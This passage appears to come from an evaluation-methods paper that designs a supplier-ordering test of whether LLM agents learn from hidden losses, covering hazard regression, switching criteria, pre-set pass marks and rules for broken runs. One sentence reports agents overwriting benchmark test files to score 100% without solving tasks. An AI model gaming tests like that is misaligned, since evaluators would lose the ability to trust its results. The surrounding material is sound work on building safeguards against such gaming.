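Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used these methods on 84,540 runs of a game based on the marshmallow test, in which an agent can take a small reward now or wait for a larger one. They also fitted a regression for the chance $h(t)$ that a run ends at step $t$ if it has not ended before:

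$$\ln\frac{h(t)}{1-h(t)} = \alpha_t + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Here $\alpha_t$ lets the chance differ from step to step, and each $\beta$ measures the effect of one experimental condition. In the resin test, the conditions would be rate, delay and visibility. If delay had a $\beta$ of −0.69, it would halve the odds of a change in each round.

A change also needs a definition that chance can't easily meet. Ho and colleagues counted an agent as locked in once it began a streak of three identical choices. Random choice takes 21 rounds on average to complete such a streak with four decks, but only seven with two suppliers. A better rule for two suppliers is that a change begins with the first Belmic order of a 20-order stretch in which at least 18 go to Belmic. An agent that flipped a coin would meet this rule in fewer than 4% of runs. Since an agent can go back to Orvane later, total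 regret should appear beside the time to change. A change that starts after round 81 leaves too few orders to complete the stretch, so the observation period for this measure ends at that round.

The same analysis can test whether a correct verbal account predicts a change. It would divide the hidden-loss runs that have not changed after ten live rounds by whether the copies made at that point gave the correct cause, then compare how soon each group changes from then on. Sorting runs by whether the agent *ever* gave a correct account would bias the comparison, because a run that takes longer to change gets more questions and so more chances to answer correctly. The comparison should also stay within one condition. Visible charges probably make both a correct account and a quick change more likely, so combining conditions would link the two even if the account had no predictive value of its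 own.

### Criteria fixed in advance

With 24 conditions and several measures, some differences will look significant by chance. The experimenter should therefore choose one main result, its pass mark and the treatment of broken runs before the first model plays. We suggest the learning score, averaged over all eight combinations of rate, delay and visibility, with these verdicts:

| 95% interval for the learning score | Verdict |
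|---|---|
| Entirely above 20 points | The agent learns from hidden losses in this test |
| Entirely below 20 points | It does not learn enough to pass |
| Includes 20 points | The test is inconclusive |

The pass mark of 20 points is a judgement, but a pass mark of zero would be too low for an agent that handles money. If runs vary as much as possible, the interval will extend about 14 points on either side of the observed score, so an agent would need to score about 34 to pass. Without the third verdict, a small test would count uncertain results as failures.

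An agent can pass this measure without changing quickly or attributing its losses correctly. To count as changing in time, it should average no more than 25 rounds before a change in the hidden-loss world, which limits the average loss to about a quarter of the maximum. To count as attributing losses correctly from its choices, it should have an attribution score whose interval is also above 20 points. A single combined grade would hide cases where an agent passes one of these criteria and fails another.

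The test itself has to be checked first. Zhu and colleagues recommend using an automatic solver to prove that a task is possible and looking closely at odd results from a pilot. Here, the rule that compares averages should pass, and the rules with a learning score of zero should fail. If a strong model fails when charges are frequent, immediate and visible, the most likely cause is a fault in the prompt or the software. Zhu and colleagues also found a benchmark in which agents could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything, so the agent must have no access to the files that contain future charges.

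The test also needs a rule for broken runs, because a fixed penalty can decide a comparison, as it did on one business in SMB Bench. In the resin test, a technical fault outside the agent's control would end the observation at that round, and the experimenter would replace the run for the learning score. If the agent refused to order or kept sending invalid orders, the workshop would earn nothing for those rounds, and the run would stay in the results.
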